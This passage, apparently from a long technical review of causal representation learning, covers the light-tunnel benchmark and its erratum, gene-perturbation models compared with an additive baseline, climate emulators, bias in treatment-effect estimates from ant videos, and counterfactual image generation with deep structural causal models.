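| CITRIS | Average R² for each variable from its own group | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for a variable from another group | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images, where the learned graph had one misplaced arrow, and badly on real ones, where it had almost four. Five training runs on the real images also gave very different graphs. The researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, so each misplaced arrow, including a reversed one, counts as two errors in this test.

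CITRIS failed on both kinds of image. An average R² of 0.092 over five variables means none can have scored above 0.46 unless another score was negative. Yet the encoder had kept some information, since another group of coordinates predicted one of the variables with an R² of about 0.62. Correlations between the variables cannot explain this, because the researchers drew the final evaluation settings independently.

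The multi-view method used four views of each case. The camera image depends on all five settings, a set of light and current readings depends only on the three colours, and each of the two angle sensors depends only on the angle of one polarizer. The image and the light readings therefore share the colours, while the image and each angle sensor share one angle. The researchers specified which part of the code each pair of views should share.

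The method largely recovered the colours but not the angles. At one typical setting in the search over training options, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only 0.38 for each angle. Each figure is an average over the encoders of the two views. The results on simulated images were not clearly better.

### What the erratum changed

In the conference abstract, Gamella, Bing and Runge wrote that the methods "all fail to recover the underlying causal factors" on a system where they should work. They later added an erratum after a discussion with Francesco Locatello, who helped develop the multi-view method, and colleagues. It corrects a statement about the R² score and clarifies whether the mixing function is *injective*, meaning that different settings always give different observations. The revised abstract is also more cautious. The scores are unchanged, so the revisions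 concern their interpretation, mainly for the multi-view method.

The original paper used the R² score to argue that the method had failed to separate shared from unshared variables. When the image and the light readings were supposed to share only the colours, their codes also predicted the second polarizer angle, with an R² of 0.64 at the same training setting. But the light readings in this view do not depend on that angle, so their code can predict it only because the researchers' causal model made the angle correlate with the colours. As in the T-MEX experiment of Yao and colleagues, a high R² of this kind does not show that the method failed.

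Injectivity matters because the multi-view theorem requires each view to determine all the variables behind it. The original paper stated that different inputs always produce different images. This is false under the simple formula above, and if it were also false for the real tunnel, the poor results on the angles would be due to the data. That is unlikely, because the same image encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with the true angles as labels.

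The results still support the narrower conclusion that the multi-view method can find the colours but misses angles that its own encoder can extract. The low scores of the other two methods do not depend on the disputed use of R², since the contrastive method is scored with a different metric and CITRIS was evaluated on independent settings.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

The comparison with simulated images helps to separate violated assumptions from failed training, and it points to different causes for different methods.

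The contrastive method probably failed because its assumptions were wrong. The same network and training procedure worked on simulated images with the same five variables, so training can succeed on a problem of this size. On real images, the average recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training options. Gamella, Bing and Runge blame the noise, since the method's code assumes a deterministic mixing function. They suggest that the method must detect interventions from subtle differences between environments, which noise can hide.

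This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the simulator also smooths out the fine reflections from the polarizer frames. Averaging many photographs of the same setting would remove most of the noise and keep the reflections. If the method then recovered the variables, this would show that noise had caused the failure. In early trials, the method also failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model did not average to zero.

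For the multi-view method, failed training is the better explanation. Removing the noise made little difference, and the supervised checks show that the networks can represent a nearly ideal solution. When trained with labels, the image encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993, and the angle-sensor encoders did so with an R² of 0.998. If the encoders returned these estimates, their codes would agree almost perfectly, which is what the method trains them to do, but training without labels did not find this solution.

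Each angle sensor's reading is almost exactly a linear function of one angle, so an encoder that simply passed the reading on would score close to 1. The average over the two encoders would then be at least about 0.5, even if the image encoder had learned nothing. The actual average of 0.38 suggests that training also made the sensor encoder discard much of the information in its input, which is a single number. This may have happened because the image encoder never picked up the faint traces of the angle, which left the sensor encoder with nothing to match. The experiment does not establish whether the search got stuck or whether the training objective, a practical substitute for the one in the theorem, favours a different solution.

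It is less clear why CITRIS fails. Noise cannot be the main problem, because the method also fails without it and its theory allows for noisy observations. The researchers designed the sequence to satisfy the method's assumptions about time and recorded interventions. A supervised network recovered the settings from these images with an R² of 0.914, so missing information cannot explain CITRIS's scores near 0.1. A failure of training is therefore likely, but nobody has found out which part fails. Training for twice as long, using the correct number of coordinates, and fixing the assignment of coordinates to variables all failed to help. The researchers left out one step of the original procedure, which selects the best model using the true variable values, because those values would not be available in practice. They suggest a simpler test with only the three colours, which would show whether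 the angles cause the failure.

### The limits of the test

The causal graph among the five settings is artificial. The computer sets red and green light so that one depends on the other, but red light does not physically cause green light in the tunnel. Gamella, Bing and Runge therefore point out that their data can test assumptions about the mixing function but not about the causal model behind it. Success in the tunnel would not show whether real variables have linear relations or mechanisms that change one at a time.

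They consider only failure truly informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complex ones. That inference is reasonable for the noise, which any camera produces. It is weaker for the polarizer angles, because they affect the image mainly through their difference, and recovering each angle depends on faint details. A rendered kitchen is far more complex, but the position of a cup in it may be easier to recover. A method that does poorly on the angles may therefore still do well on clearly visible objects.

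The choice of methods also limits the conclusions. The researchers tested only three because working code was often unavailable. They argue that theory is no longer the only bottleneck and that the field should put equal effort into robust implementations. The multi-view result supports this argument, since better theory alone would not help training find a solution that the network can already represent.

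### Causal discovery with known variables

*Causal discovery*, the task of finding the causal graph among variables that have already been measured, has gone considerably better on the same apparatus. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on many kinds of synthetic causal models so that it can output a graph from a table of measurements without further training. *FoundCause* (2026) describes the light-tunnel task as having 20 variables, 39 arrows and 10,000 observations without interventions. CDFM's precision of 0.889 and recall of 0.615 correspond to finding 24 of the 39 arrows and adding three false ones.

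Older methods did much worse. PC, a standard algorithm based on independence tests, found only nine of the arrows. Gamella and colleagues had already reported that two other algorithms could detect the strong linear effects of the colours on the sensors but did poorly on the polarizer angles, so the angles are difficult even for methods that receive them as numbers. Even with interventional data, the algorithm GIES made many errors on a light-tunnel task in *CausalArena* (2026). It found 72% of the arrows, but 58% of the arrows it proposed were false.

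These results suggest that recovering variables from pixels is a large part of the difficulty, but the two tasks are not directly comparable. CDFM's task is to identify physical effects, such as that of the red light on a sensor, while the contrastive method has to find the settings first and then the artificial dependencies among them.

Later work with the light tunnel has mostly avoided that first step. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict how the red light affects a sensor, but the colour settings and sensor readings are given and only the polarizers are hidden. Kostin and colleagues used images, but they also used labels to predict the light's brightness. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the 2025 test or recovered all five settings from its real images without labels.

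## Applications to cells, climate and animal behaviour

In the light tunnel, researchers knew every variable and wrote the causal graph themselves. Scientists who study cells, the climate or animals usually know neither the right variables nor the graph, so they have more to gain from a method that finds them. Cell biology is a natural place to start because some of its experiments nearly meet the theorems' assumptions.

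### Thousands of interventions on living cells

A cell makes a protein by first copying a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), so the number of mRNA copies is a rough measure of the gene's activity. *Perturb-seq* measures how gene activity changes when researchers alter a gene. They add guide molecules to a large pool of cells, and each guide directs the gene-editing tool CRISPR to one gene. Depending on the version of CRISPR, the gene stops working, becomes less active or becomes more active. Hours or days later, the researchers count the mRNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell and read a barcode that identifies its guide.

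Most of the work below uses two such screens. Norman and colleagues (2019) raised the activity of about 100 genes in leukaemia cells, one or two at a time, and measured about 100,000 cells. Replogle and colleagues (2022) reduced the activity of about 10,000 genes, one at a time, and measured about 2 million cells.

Each guide creates an environment with a recorded intervention. In the Norman screen, each environment contains between 50 and 2,000 cells. No cell is measured both before and after an intervention, but most of the interventional theorems do not need such pairs. The latent variables would be *gene programs*, sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Moran and Aragam suggest that a causal graph over a few programs may be easier to learn than one over thousands of genes.

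Perturbation screens do not fully meet the theorems' assumptions. Most theorems assume that an intervention changes one latent variable, but a guide changes one gene, which may take part in several programs. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that the theorems also usually require an intervention on every latent variable, whereas most of a cell's activity stays the same under all the perturbations in a typical screen.

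### Three models of gene programs

Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, adapted mechanism sparsity to these data. Each latent variable in their model, sVAE+, represents the activity of one biological process. Under perturbation a, process i follows

z_i ~ Normal(γ_i × μ_i, 1),

where γ_i is 1 if the perturbation targets the process and 0 if it does not, and μ_i is the size of the shift. The model assumes in advance that each perturbation has few targets. A neural network converts the latent variables into the expected share of each gene in the cell's mRNA, and a noise model accounts for the randomness of the counts. As in the iVAE, the latent variables are independent once the perturbation is known. The learned graph therefore links perturbations to processes but contains no arrows from one process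 to another.

In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) centre their model on causal links between latent variables. They assume a polynomial mixing function, at least one intervention on each latent variable, and no effects that cancel out in certain ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that a learner can identify which perturbations act on the same latent variable and recover the causal graph among these variables. Because the interventions may be soft, a learned variable can still be mixed with its causes, but the learner can predict the effects of combining interventions on different variables.

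Their method, a discrepancy-based autoencoder, works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns an unperturbed cell into noise terms.
2. A second network assigns the guide to one latent variable and chooses how far to shift it.
3. A causal layer computes the latent variables with this shift.
4. A decoder produces the mRNA profile of a virtual perturbed cell.

There is no measurement of that same cell after the perturbation, so training compares the population of virtual cells with the population of real perturbed cells and reduces the difference between their distributions. To predict the combined effect of two guides, the user applies both shifts.

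SAMS-VAE, by Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, has no causal graph among the latent variables. It uses a simple sum:

latent state = the cell's own state + Σ (mask_t × offset_t),

where t runs over the perturbations the cell received. Each mask is a list of zeros and ones, mostly zeros, so a perturbation moves the cell along only a few latent coordinates. Since the offsets add up, the model can make a prediction for a pair of genes after training on each gene alone. sVAE+ cannot do this because it treats every pair as a new perturbation.

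### Judging a model when nobody knows the variables

Scores such as the MCC require the true variables, which nobody has for these cells. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways to evaluate a causal model. Researchers can compare its graph with an accepted one, ask experts whether its links are plausible, or test its predictions on new data from familiar conditions. They can also test its predictions for interventions that were absent from training, which Brouillard, Squires and colleagues consider closest to what most users want. Such tests are rare in causal discovery. Researchers omitted these tests 89% of the time even when they used real data sets that contained interventions.

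The three cell models were tested on new perturbations or new combinations, but some tests were more demanding than others. Lopez and colleagues held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects in the Norman screen. After training on the rest, they kept the decoder fixed and fitted the latent distribution for each new perturbation to cells that had received it. This tests whether the learned processes can describe a new perturbation, but not whether the model can predict its effect beforehand. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 775.3 for sVAE+, 776.3 for an ordinary VAE and 777.9 for the iVAE. These differences are small, though larger than the variation between runs. On a subset of the Replogle screen, they held out one biological pathway at a time, and sVAE+ did best for most of the eight pathways.

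Lopez and colleagues also explain why the sparsity assumption may fail. A perturbation may act on only one pathway at first, but feedback can spread its effects to others before anyone measures the cells. Repeated measurements over time could help separate the first effect from the later ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained a model on unperturbed cells and on cells with one altered gene, then predicted the effects of altering 112 pairs of genes. The average R² was 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most.

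The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because some genes are always much more active than others. Suppose the genes' average log activity has a standard deviation of 1 across genes, and a perturbation shifts each gene by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that predicts no change would have an R² of 0.99. A better score is the correlation between predicted and observed changes from the unperturbed state, often called delta correlation.

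Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the causal layer. The layer showed no benefit in this experiment for pairs of genes, the kind of combination that motivated the theory. The two versions had the same R² to three decimals, and the mismatch with the real distribution was 0.427 without the layer and 0.432 with it. For single genes, the layer lowered the mismatch slightly, from 0.348 to 0.324.

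Bereket and Karaletsos reported the correlation between predicted and observed changes for 722 perturbations from the Replogle screen. It was 0.765 for SAMS-VAE, 0.605 for sVAE+, and also 0.765 for a conditional VAE, which simply receives the perturbation label as an extra input. SAMS-VAE assigned clearly higher probability than the other two to the counts in held-out cells. On unseen perturbation pairs from the Norman screen, a version without sparse masks did about as well as the full model, so adding the offsets seems to matter more for combinations than making them sparse.

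The sparse masks may be more useful for interpretation. Bereket and Karaletsos trained a classifier to predict a gene's known pathway from its mask, and it was right 89% of the time with masks from SAMS-VAE and 78% with masks from sVAE+. Zhang and colleagues compared their learned graph with earlier findings and confirmed some links, such as the one from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1. A few confirmed links are weak evidence for the graph without counts of the known links it misses and the false ones it contains.

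### The additive baseline

None of these tests included the simplest prediction for a pair of genes, which is to add their separate effects. Suppose a third gene has a log activity of 2.0 in unperturbed cells, 3.0 when researchers activate gene A, and 2.5 when they activate gene B. The *additive baseline* predicts

3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5

when they activate both. It has no parameters to train and uses no data from pairs.

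Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared this baseline with seven deep learning models on the Norman screen. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were *foundation models*, which are trained on measurements of very many cells and then adapted to a task. The other two were GEARS, which uses known relationships between genes, and CPA, an autoencoder that adds perturbation effects in its latent space. The models were trained on all 100 single perturbations and half of the 124 pairs, then tested on the other half. All seven had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

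They also tested whether the models could find *genetic interactions*, where the effect of perturbing two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. About 4% of the combinations of gene pair and measured gene in the full data were interactions. No model found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the unperturbed state.

For perturbations of single genes that were absent from training, no deep model consistently beat either of two baselines, the average over all training perturbations and a small linear model. The most accurate approach was a linear model that learned about the perturbations from a separate perturbation screen. Data from other interventions were therefore more useful than pretraining on large collections of cells.

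None of the seven was a causal representation learning model in the sense of this field. CPA comes closest, since SAMS-VAE borrows its idea of adding effects, but CPA has no identifiability guarantee. The study therefore did not test sVAE+, the discrepancy-based autoencoder or SAMS-VAE, but it implies that these models need to beat more than other neural networks. Weak baselines had been common. For example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on unseen single genes with a prediction of no change, CPA, and a method that spreads effects along an inferred gene network.

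A simple causal model would also predict that the effects of perturbations add. If the latent variables follow linear equations, each perturbation shifts one of them, and the log activity of every gene is a weighted sum of them, then the average effect of applying two shifts together is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues used linear equations and shifts in their causal layer, so their model can depart from addition only through its nonlinear encoder and decoder. The additive baseline's strong performance is therefore not evidence against causal assumptions. It suggests that, on this screen, learning a latent representation introduced more error than its extra flexibility removed.

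Other benchmarks gave similar results at first. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading deep models. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten data sets and found that averages of the training cells did about as well. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on the scores used in several newer benchmarks, and calls the question unsettled.

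In 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared the causal models with each other under one protocol. They added their own model, PerturbedVAE, which has separate latent variables for what perturbations change and what they leave unchanged. They also included SENA, a variant of the discrepancy-based autoencoder.

| Model | Error on unseen gene pairs (Norman) | Delta correlation, familiar single genes (Replogle) |
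|---|---|---|
| SENA | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Discrepancy-based autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| sVAE+ | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| PerturbedVAE | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The correlations in the last column are low even though the models were trained on the same perturbations. SAMS-VAE's 0.16 is far below the 0.765 that Bereket and Karaletsos reported for their selection of the Replogle data, so results from different protocols are hard to compare.

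The additive baseline predicted the average effects of unseen pairs better than PerturbedVAE did. Its error was 2.54, compared with 3.72 for PerturbedVAE and 4.68 for GEARS, and its delta correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.69 and 0.46. PerturbedVAE was the best of the causal models, so the additive baseline would probably have outperformed the others too.

Jiang and colleagues reply that addition will fail where genes interact strongly, and that averages hide differences between individual cells. On individual cells, they report an R² of 0.98 for PerturbedVAE and a negative R² for the additive baseline. But the baseline's error on the same cells was slightly lower, at 0.442 compared with 0.449. This is hard to reconcile with the R² scores, because a smaller squared error on the same data should give a higher R². Their point about gene interactions is reasonable, but it needs a test on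 gene pairs that interact strongly.

Such a test appeared in November 2026, for a model without causal structure. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) trains a plain neural network to predict the effect of one gene at a time. For a pair, it applies the network to gene A and then gene B, repeats this in the opposite order, and averages the two results. On 111 unseen pairs from the Norman screen, this beat the additive baseline both at capturing the pattern of changes and at predicting activity levels. It did so for the pairs whose combined effects were closest to additive as well as for those furthest from it.

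OCCAM also used data from other sources. Its encoder had been trained on about 1.4 million mRNA profiles, and its inputs included gene networks, written descriptions of genes and protein sequences. Bendidi and colleagues retrained four recent competitors, none of which was a causal representation learning model. Their result shows that a learned model can now beat addition on this screen without latent causal variables.

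### Regions of the climate

Climate scientists study how phenomena such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, affect the weather in distant places. They have long records from thousands of locations, but they cannot experiment on the Pacific. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes a strong assumption about the mixing function. Each measurement can depend on only one latent variable, plus noise, so each latent variable corresponds to a group of locations.

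Suppose P describes the Pacific and A the Atlantic, but an encoder returns P + A and P − A. A temperature reading in the Pacific then depends on both learned variables, because P is half their sum. The assumption forbids this, which rules out the encoder without any intervention. The theorem shows that the true variables can be recovered up to their order and an elementwise transformation. The method, CDSD, jointly learns the regions and a graph of how each region affects the others at later time steps.

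The assumption is easy to understand but may be false in places. For example, the weather in Indonesia could depend on both the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. Two regions could also appear linked because of a common influence that the model leaves out.

The researchers could check the learned regions and links on simulated data. For real records of sea-level air pressure, the true graph is unknown, so they had to judge whether the results were plausible and compare them with an older method that first finds the regions and then looks for links. A plausible map is useful to a climate scientist, but it does not confirm that the arrows between regions are right.

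Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*. An *emulator* is a fast substitute for a computationally demanding climate simulation. It predicts one time step, uses the result as input for the next, and can drift into unrealistic states as errors build up. Their filter counteracts this drift by favouring predictions with realistic spatial patterns. They tested the emulator on synthetic data with known links and on the output of two climate models.

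An emulator could reproduce the statistics of a climate model and still have the wrong causal links. Simulations allow a stronger test of these links than historical records do, because researchers can hold the temperature of one ocean region fixed in the climate model, rerun it, and compare the result with the emulator's prediction for the same intervention.

### Grooming ants and biased estimates

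In some experiments, the scientist already knows which variable matters and needs a model only to measure it. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed ants in a randomized experiment, ISTAnt, to test how applying microparticles to an ant affects grooming by its nestmates. Watching all the videos takes a lot of time, so a biologist might label some and train a classifier to label the rest. Because the treatment is randomly assigned, its effect is the difference in grooming between the groups.

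The classifier can still bias the estimate. Suppose ants groom in 30% of the treated frames and 20% of the control frames, a true difference of 10 percentage points. Two classifiers are each wrong on 6% of the frames in both groups:

| Classifier | Errors in treated videos | Errors in control videos | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Half misses, half false alarms | Half misses, half false alarms | 30% − 20% = 10 points |
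| Second | All false alarms | All misses | 36% − 14% = 22 points |

Both are 94% accurate, but the second more than doubles the effect. A classifier could make such errors if it learned to recognize traces of the treatment itself.

Cadei and colleagues compared 6,480 classifiers built on pretrained image models. The choice of videos to label and other modelling choices significantly affected the estimated treatment effect, and a classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict how good its estimate was. They could check this because people had labelled the grooming in the videos.

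Converting probabilities into yes-or-no answers can also bias the estimated treatment effect. Suppose a classifier correctly gives every treated frame a 40% chance of grooming and every control frame a 20% chance. The average probabilities differ by 20 percentage points, which is the correct effect. If the biologist counts only frames with a probability above 50%, she finds no grooming in either group and estimates an effect of zero.

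This experiment offers several views and interventions, but according to Yao and colleagues, who proposed the general theory of invariance, it does not meet the assumptions of existing multi-view or interventional methods for causal representation learning. In 2025 they instead required a property of the classifier to stay the same across recording conditions, which improved the estimated treatment effects.

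Requiring equal error rates in both treatment groups would not rule out the second classifier in the example, because its error rate is the same in both. The average prediction must instead match the true frequency of grooming within each group. Checking this requires some labelled videos from both groups.

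## Generating counterfactual images with deep structural causal models

Deep structural causal models start from more knowledge than the biologist with the ant videos, who already knew which variable to measure. Every training image comes with labels for the relevant variables, such as a patient's age, sex and disease, and usually with the causal graph too. The model has to learn the mechanisms, including the one that produces the image. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate task from causal representation learning. The labels remove most of the difficulty of finding the variables, and the remaining problem is to generate counterfactuals, such as how a patient's scan would look if she were ten years older.

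### A thicker digit, step by step

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, tested the idea on handwritten digits. They altered the digits with a program, so that stroke thickness t affects brightness i, and both affect the image x:

- t := 0.5 + U_T
- i := 64 + 191 × σ(0.5 × U_I + 2t − 5)
- x := the handwriting U_X, redrawn with thickness t and brightness i

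Here U_T is a positive random number, U_I is standard Gaussian noise, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an image shows a 7 with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise for this image. At thickness 2.5, a brightness of 183 requires U_I = 1. U_X is the handwriting of this particular 7.
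2. Change a variable, for example by replacing the first equation with t := 3.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The new brightness is 64 + 191 × σ(1.5) = 220, so the program redraws the same 7 with thickness 3 and brightness 220.

A typical digit of thickness 3 has a brightness of 204. This 7 ends up brighter because it was already bright for its thickness. If we set its brightness to 100 instead, its thickness would stay at 2.5, because brightness does not affect thickness.

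A trained model has to estimate these equations from labelled images. Pawlowski and colleagues knew the true equations, so they could compare the model's counterfactuals with the correct ones. They increased the thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel for three models:

| Model | Error when reconstructing the original | Error against the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| No links between the variables or to the image | 4.50 | 41.6 |
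| Both variables affect the image, but thickness does not affect brightness | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full causal graph | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The second model reconstructed the images best and had a better lower bound on the likelihood of the data than the full model. Someone who chose a model by these measures of fit would have picked one with almost twice the counterfactual error.

### How a network can produce the image

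The hardest step is to infer the noise behind an image. A *normalizing flow* makes this exact, because it is an invertible function from noise to data. But each of its intermediate steps needs as many dimensions as the image, which takes a lot of computation. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore used flows only for thickness and brightness, and a variational autoencoder for the image. Its decoder predicts an average image μ from the code z and the variables. In their experiments, the counterfactual was

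new image = old image + μ(z, new variables) − μ(z, old variables).

The decoder's own pictures are often blurry, but this sum keeps the fine detail of the original. Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans. Raising a person's age in the model made the brain slightly smaller and its fluid-filled cavities slightly larger, while the pattern of folds stayed the same. Nobody has the true counterfactual scan, but they suggest that a second scan of the same person a few years later could approximate it.

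*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), which has several layers of codes. The HVAE produced sharp images of 192 by 192 pixels, but its detailed codes caused a new problem. If the codes already record the signs of a disease, the decoder can still draw those signs when the disease variable is set to healthy.

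To fix this, they trained the model further, using classifiers that predict the variables from each generated image, until the predictions matched the requested values. On chest X-rays, the AUC for requested changes to disease rose from 0.724 to 0.982, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. However, the same classifiers were used for training and scoring, so part of the gain may come from images that suit these particular classifiers. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) addresses the same problem with guidance from a network that outlines structures in the image.

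*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) develops another image mechanism using *diffusion models*, which learn to turn noise into an image in many small steps. Running the steps backwards without extra randomness gives the noise for a particular image, and running them forwards again with a changed variable gives the counterfactual. *Flow matching* similarly learns a smooth path between noise and images that a model can follow in either direction.

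### Tests that need no true counterfactual

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) derives three tests from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let F(x, a, b) be the image model's output when it changes the variables of image x from a to b.

- **Composition:** changing nothing should return the same image, so F(x, a, a) = x.
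- **Effectiveness:** the variables in the new image F(x, a, b) should equal b.
- **Reversibility:** changing the variables and then changing them back should return the original, so F(F(x, a, b), b, a) = x. This holds only if the image mechanism is invertible.

A useless model can do well on some of these tests. Monteiro and colleagues included one that always returns its input. This model scored perfectly on composition and reversibility but showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. Another ignored its input and drew a new digit, which matched the request 97% of the time but lost the original handwriting. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore treats the tests as inconclusive unless one model does best on all three. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, which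 checks whether changing variables one by one gives the same image as changing them together.

Editing faces involves the same trade-off between preserving the original image and making the requested change. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles with a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) that had 42 layers of codes. Keeping the codes from only eight layers, rather than all 42, raised the F1 score for the requested smile from 0.848 to 0.933, but it also raised the composition error from 3.7 to 20.9. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) found the HVAE more effective than an ordinary VAE and a generative adversarial network in most cases on digits, faces and brain scans, although on faces it too failed to make the requested changes at first.

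The more recent *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compares four image mechanisms on chest X-rays. One of the variables is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The paper's own method, RadCF, uses flow matching on compressed images.

| | HVAE | Diffusion | Flow on pixels | RadCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
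| Effusion changed as requested | 99% | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| Original sex still recognizable after changing effusion | 77% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Sex changed as requested | 98% | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Composition error | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Reversibility error after changing effusion | 0.246 | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

The HVAE made almost every requested edit but often changed the patient's apparent sex along with the effusion. The flow on pixels preserved the patient best but changed the effusion only half the time. RadCF is a reasonable compromise, though a third of its effusion edits still failed. After pretraining on another collection of X-rays and training on only 5% of the new collection, it changed the camera view successfully in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same 5%.

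### Different counterfactuals from the same data

Even perfect scores on all three tests would not show that a counterfactual is correct. Suppose a second model of the digits uses −U_I instead of U_I whenever the thickness is above 2.75. Since U_I and −U_I have the same distribution, both models give the same distribution of brightness at every thickness and the same result for every intervention. But for the 7 with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183, the first model predicts a brightness of 220 at thickness 3, while the second predicts 64 + 191 × σ(0.5) = 183.

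Telling the two models apart would require images of the same digit before and after its thickness changes, as in the paired data of Brehmer and colleagues. More unpaired images would not distinguish them, and neither would experiments that set the thickness of other digits. Both models also pass the three tests, since they return the original when nothing changes, give the digit the requested thickness, and recover the original brightness when the thickness returns to 2.5.

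The alternative is to assume more about the mechanism. Assuming that brightness increases with the noise at every thickness rules out the second model. The 7 is brighter than 84% of digits with its thickness, so at thickness 3 it must also be brighter than 84% of digits with that thickness, which gives a brightness of 220. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) gives this *strict monotonicity* as the condition that makes counterfactuals identifiable when the noise terms are independent. Invertibility alone is not enough, because U_I can be recovered exactly in the second model too.

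An image has thousands of pixels, so its noise has no single order from low to high. The 2025 work on optimal transport extends monotonicity to this case by selecting, roughly, the mapping that moves noise to images with the least total displacement. This makes the answer unique, but we still have to assume the real process follows the same rule. RadCF loses this guarantee for pixels because it compresses the image first. Like most such models, it also assumes the variables have no unrecorded common causes. Xing and colleagues think real data probably violate this assumption, which cannot be tested directly with observational data.

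### CausalVAE and the CelebA graphs

CausalVAE, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, lies between the two tasks because it uses labels during training but learns the causal graph. It learns the graph in a layer of causal equations between the encoder and the decoder, much as Schölkopf and colleagues had sketched.

CausalVAE and several later models use CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. One common version has a causal graph over gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth, and another has one over age, gender, beard and baldness. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) argue in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* that researchers imposed these graphs without good evidence.

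They object, for instance, to an arrow from gender to open eyes, which has no biological or behavioural justification. They also reject the arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald and some old people are not. The second objection is weak, since a structural causal model includes noise and a cause need not determine its effect. Statistical tests by Zhu and colleagues in 2023 provide a stronger argument. One version of the graph implies that age is independent of gender, and the other implies that gender is independent of smiling, but Zhu and colleagues found clear dependence in both cases.

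Zhu and colleagues responded by keeping only a subset of photographs in which these variables were independent. This makes the data fit the graph but is not evidence that the graph is correct. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suggest that a hidden common cause may explain the dependence. It could also come from how the dataset was assembled, for example if it contains more young actresses than young actors. In either case, a counterfactual face may look realistic but show the wrong effects of a change. Many models also treat the yes-or-no labels as continuous, so they generate faces for values between "bald" and "not bald" that the labels do not define.

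Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also tried to reproduce the published results for CausalVAE. The released code covered only the two synthetic data sets, a drawn pendulum with its shadow and a container with flowing water. They trained the model ten times on each and measured how closely the learned variables tracked the labels, using the *maximal information coefficient* (at most 100):

| Data | Originally reported | All ten runs | Best five runs |
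|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Flowing water | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

The best runs match the original report's results for flowing water but not for the pendulum. The large spread between runs resembles the variation across random seeds in Locatello and colleagues' study, even though this model uses labels. Results on CelebA are hard to compare because groups trained on 20,000, 30,000 or more than 200,000 photographs and did not publish which ones they used.

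Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose combining the scores into one, the area of a modified radar plot. With their formula, the normalized area is the average of the scores, so it depends on which scores are included. On the pendulum, CausalVAE separated the variables best by most measures, but it came last of three models on the combined score because its images were poor.

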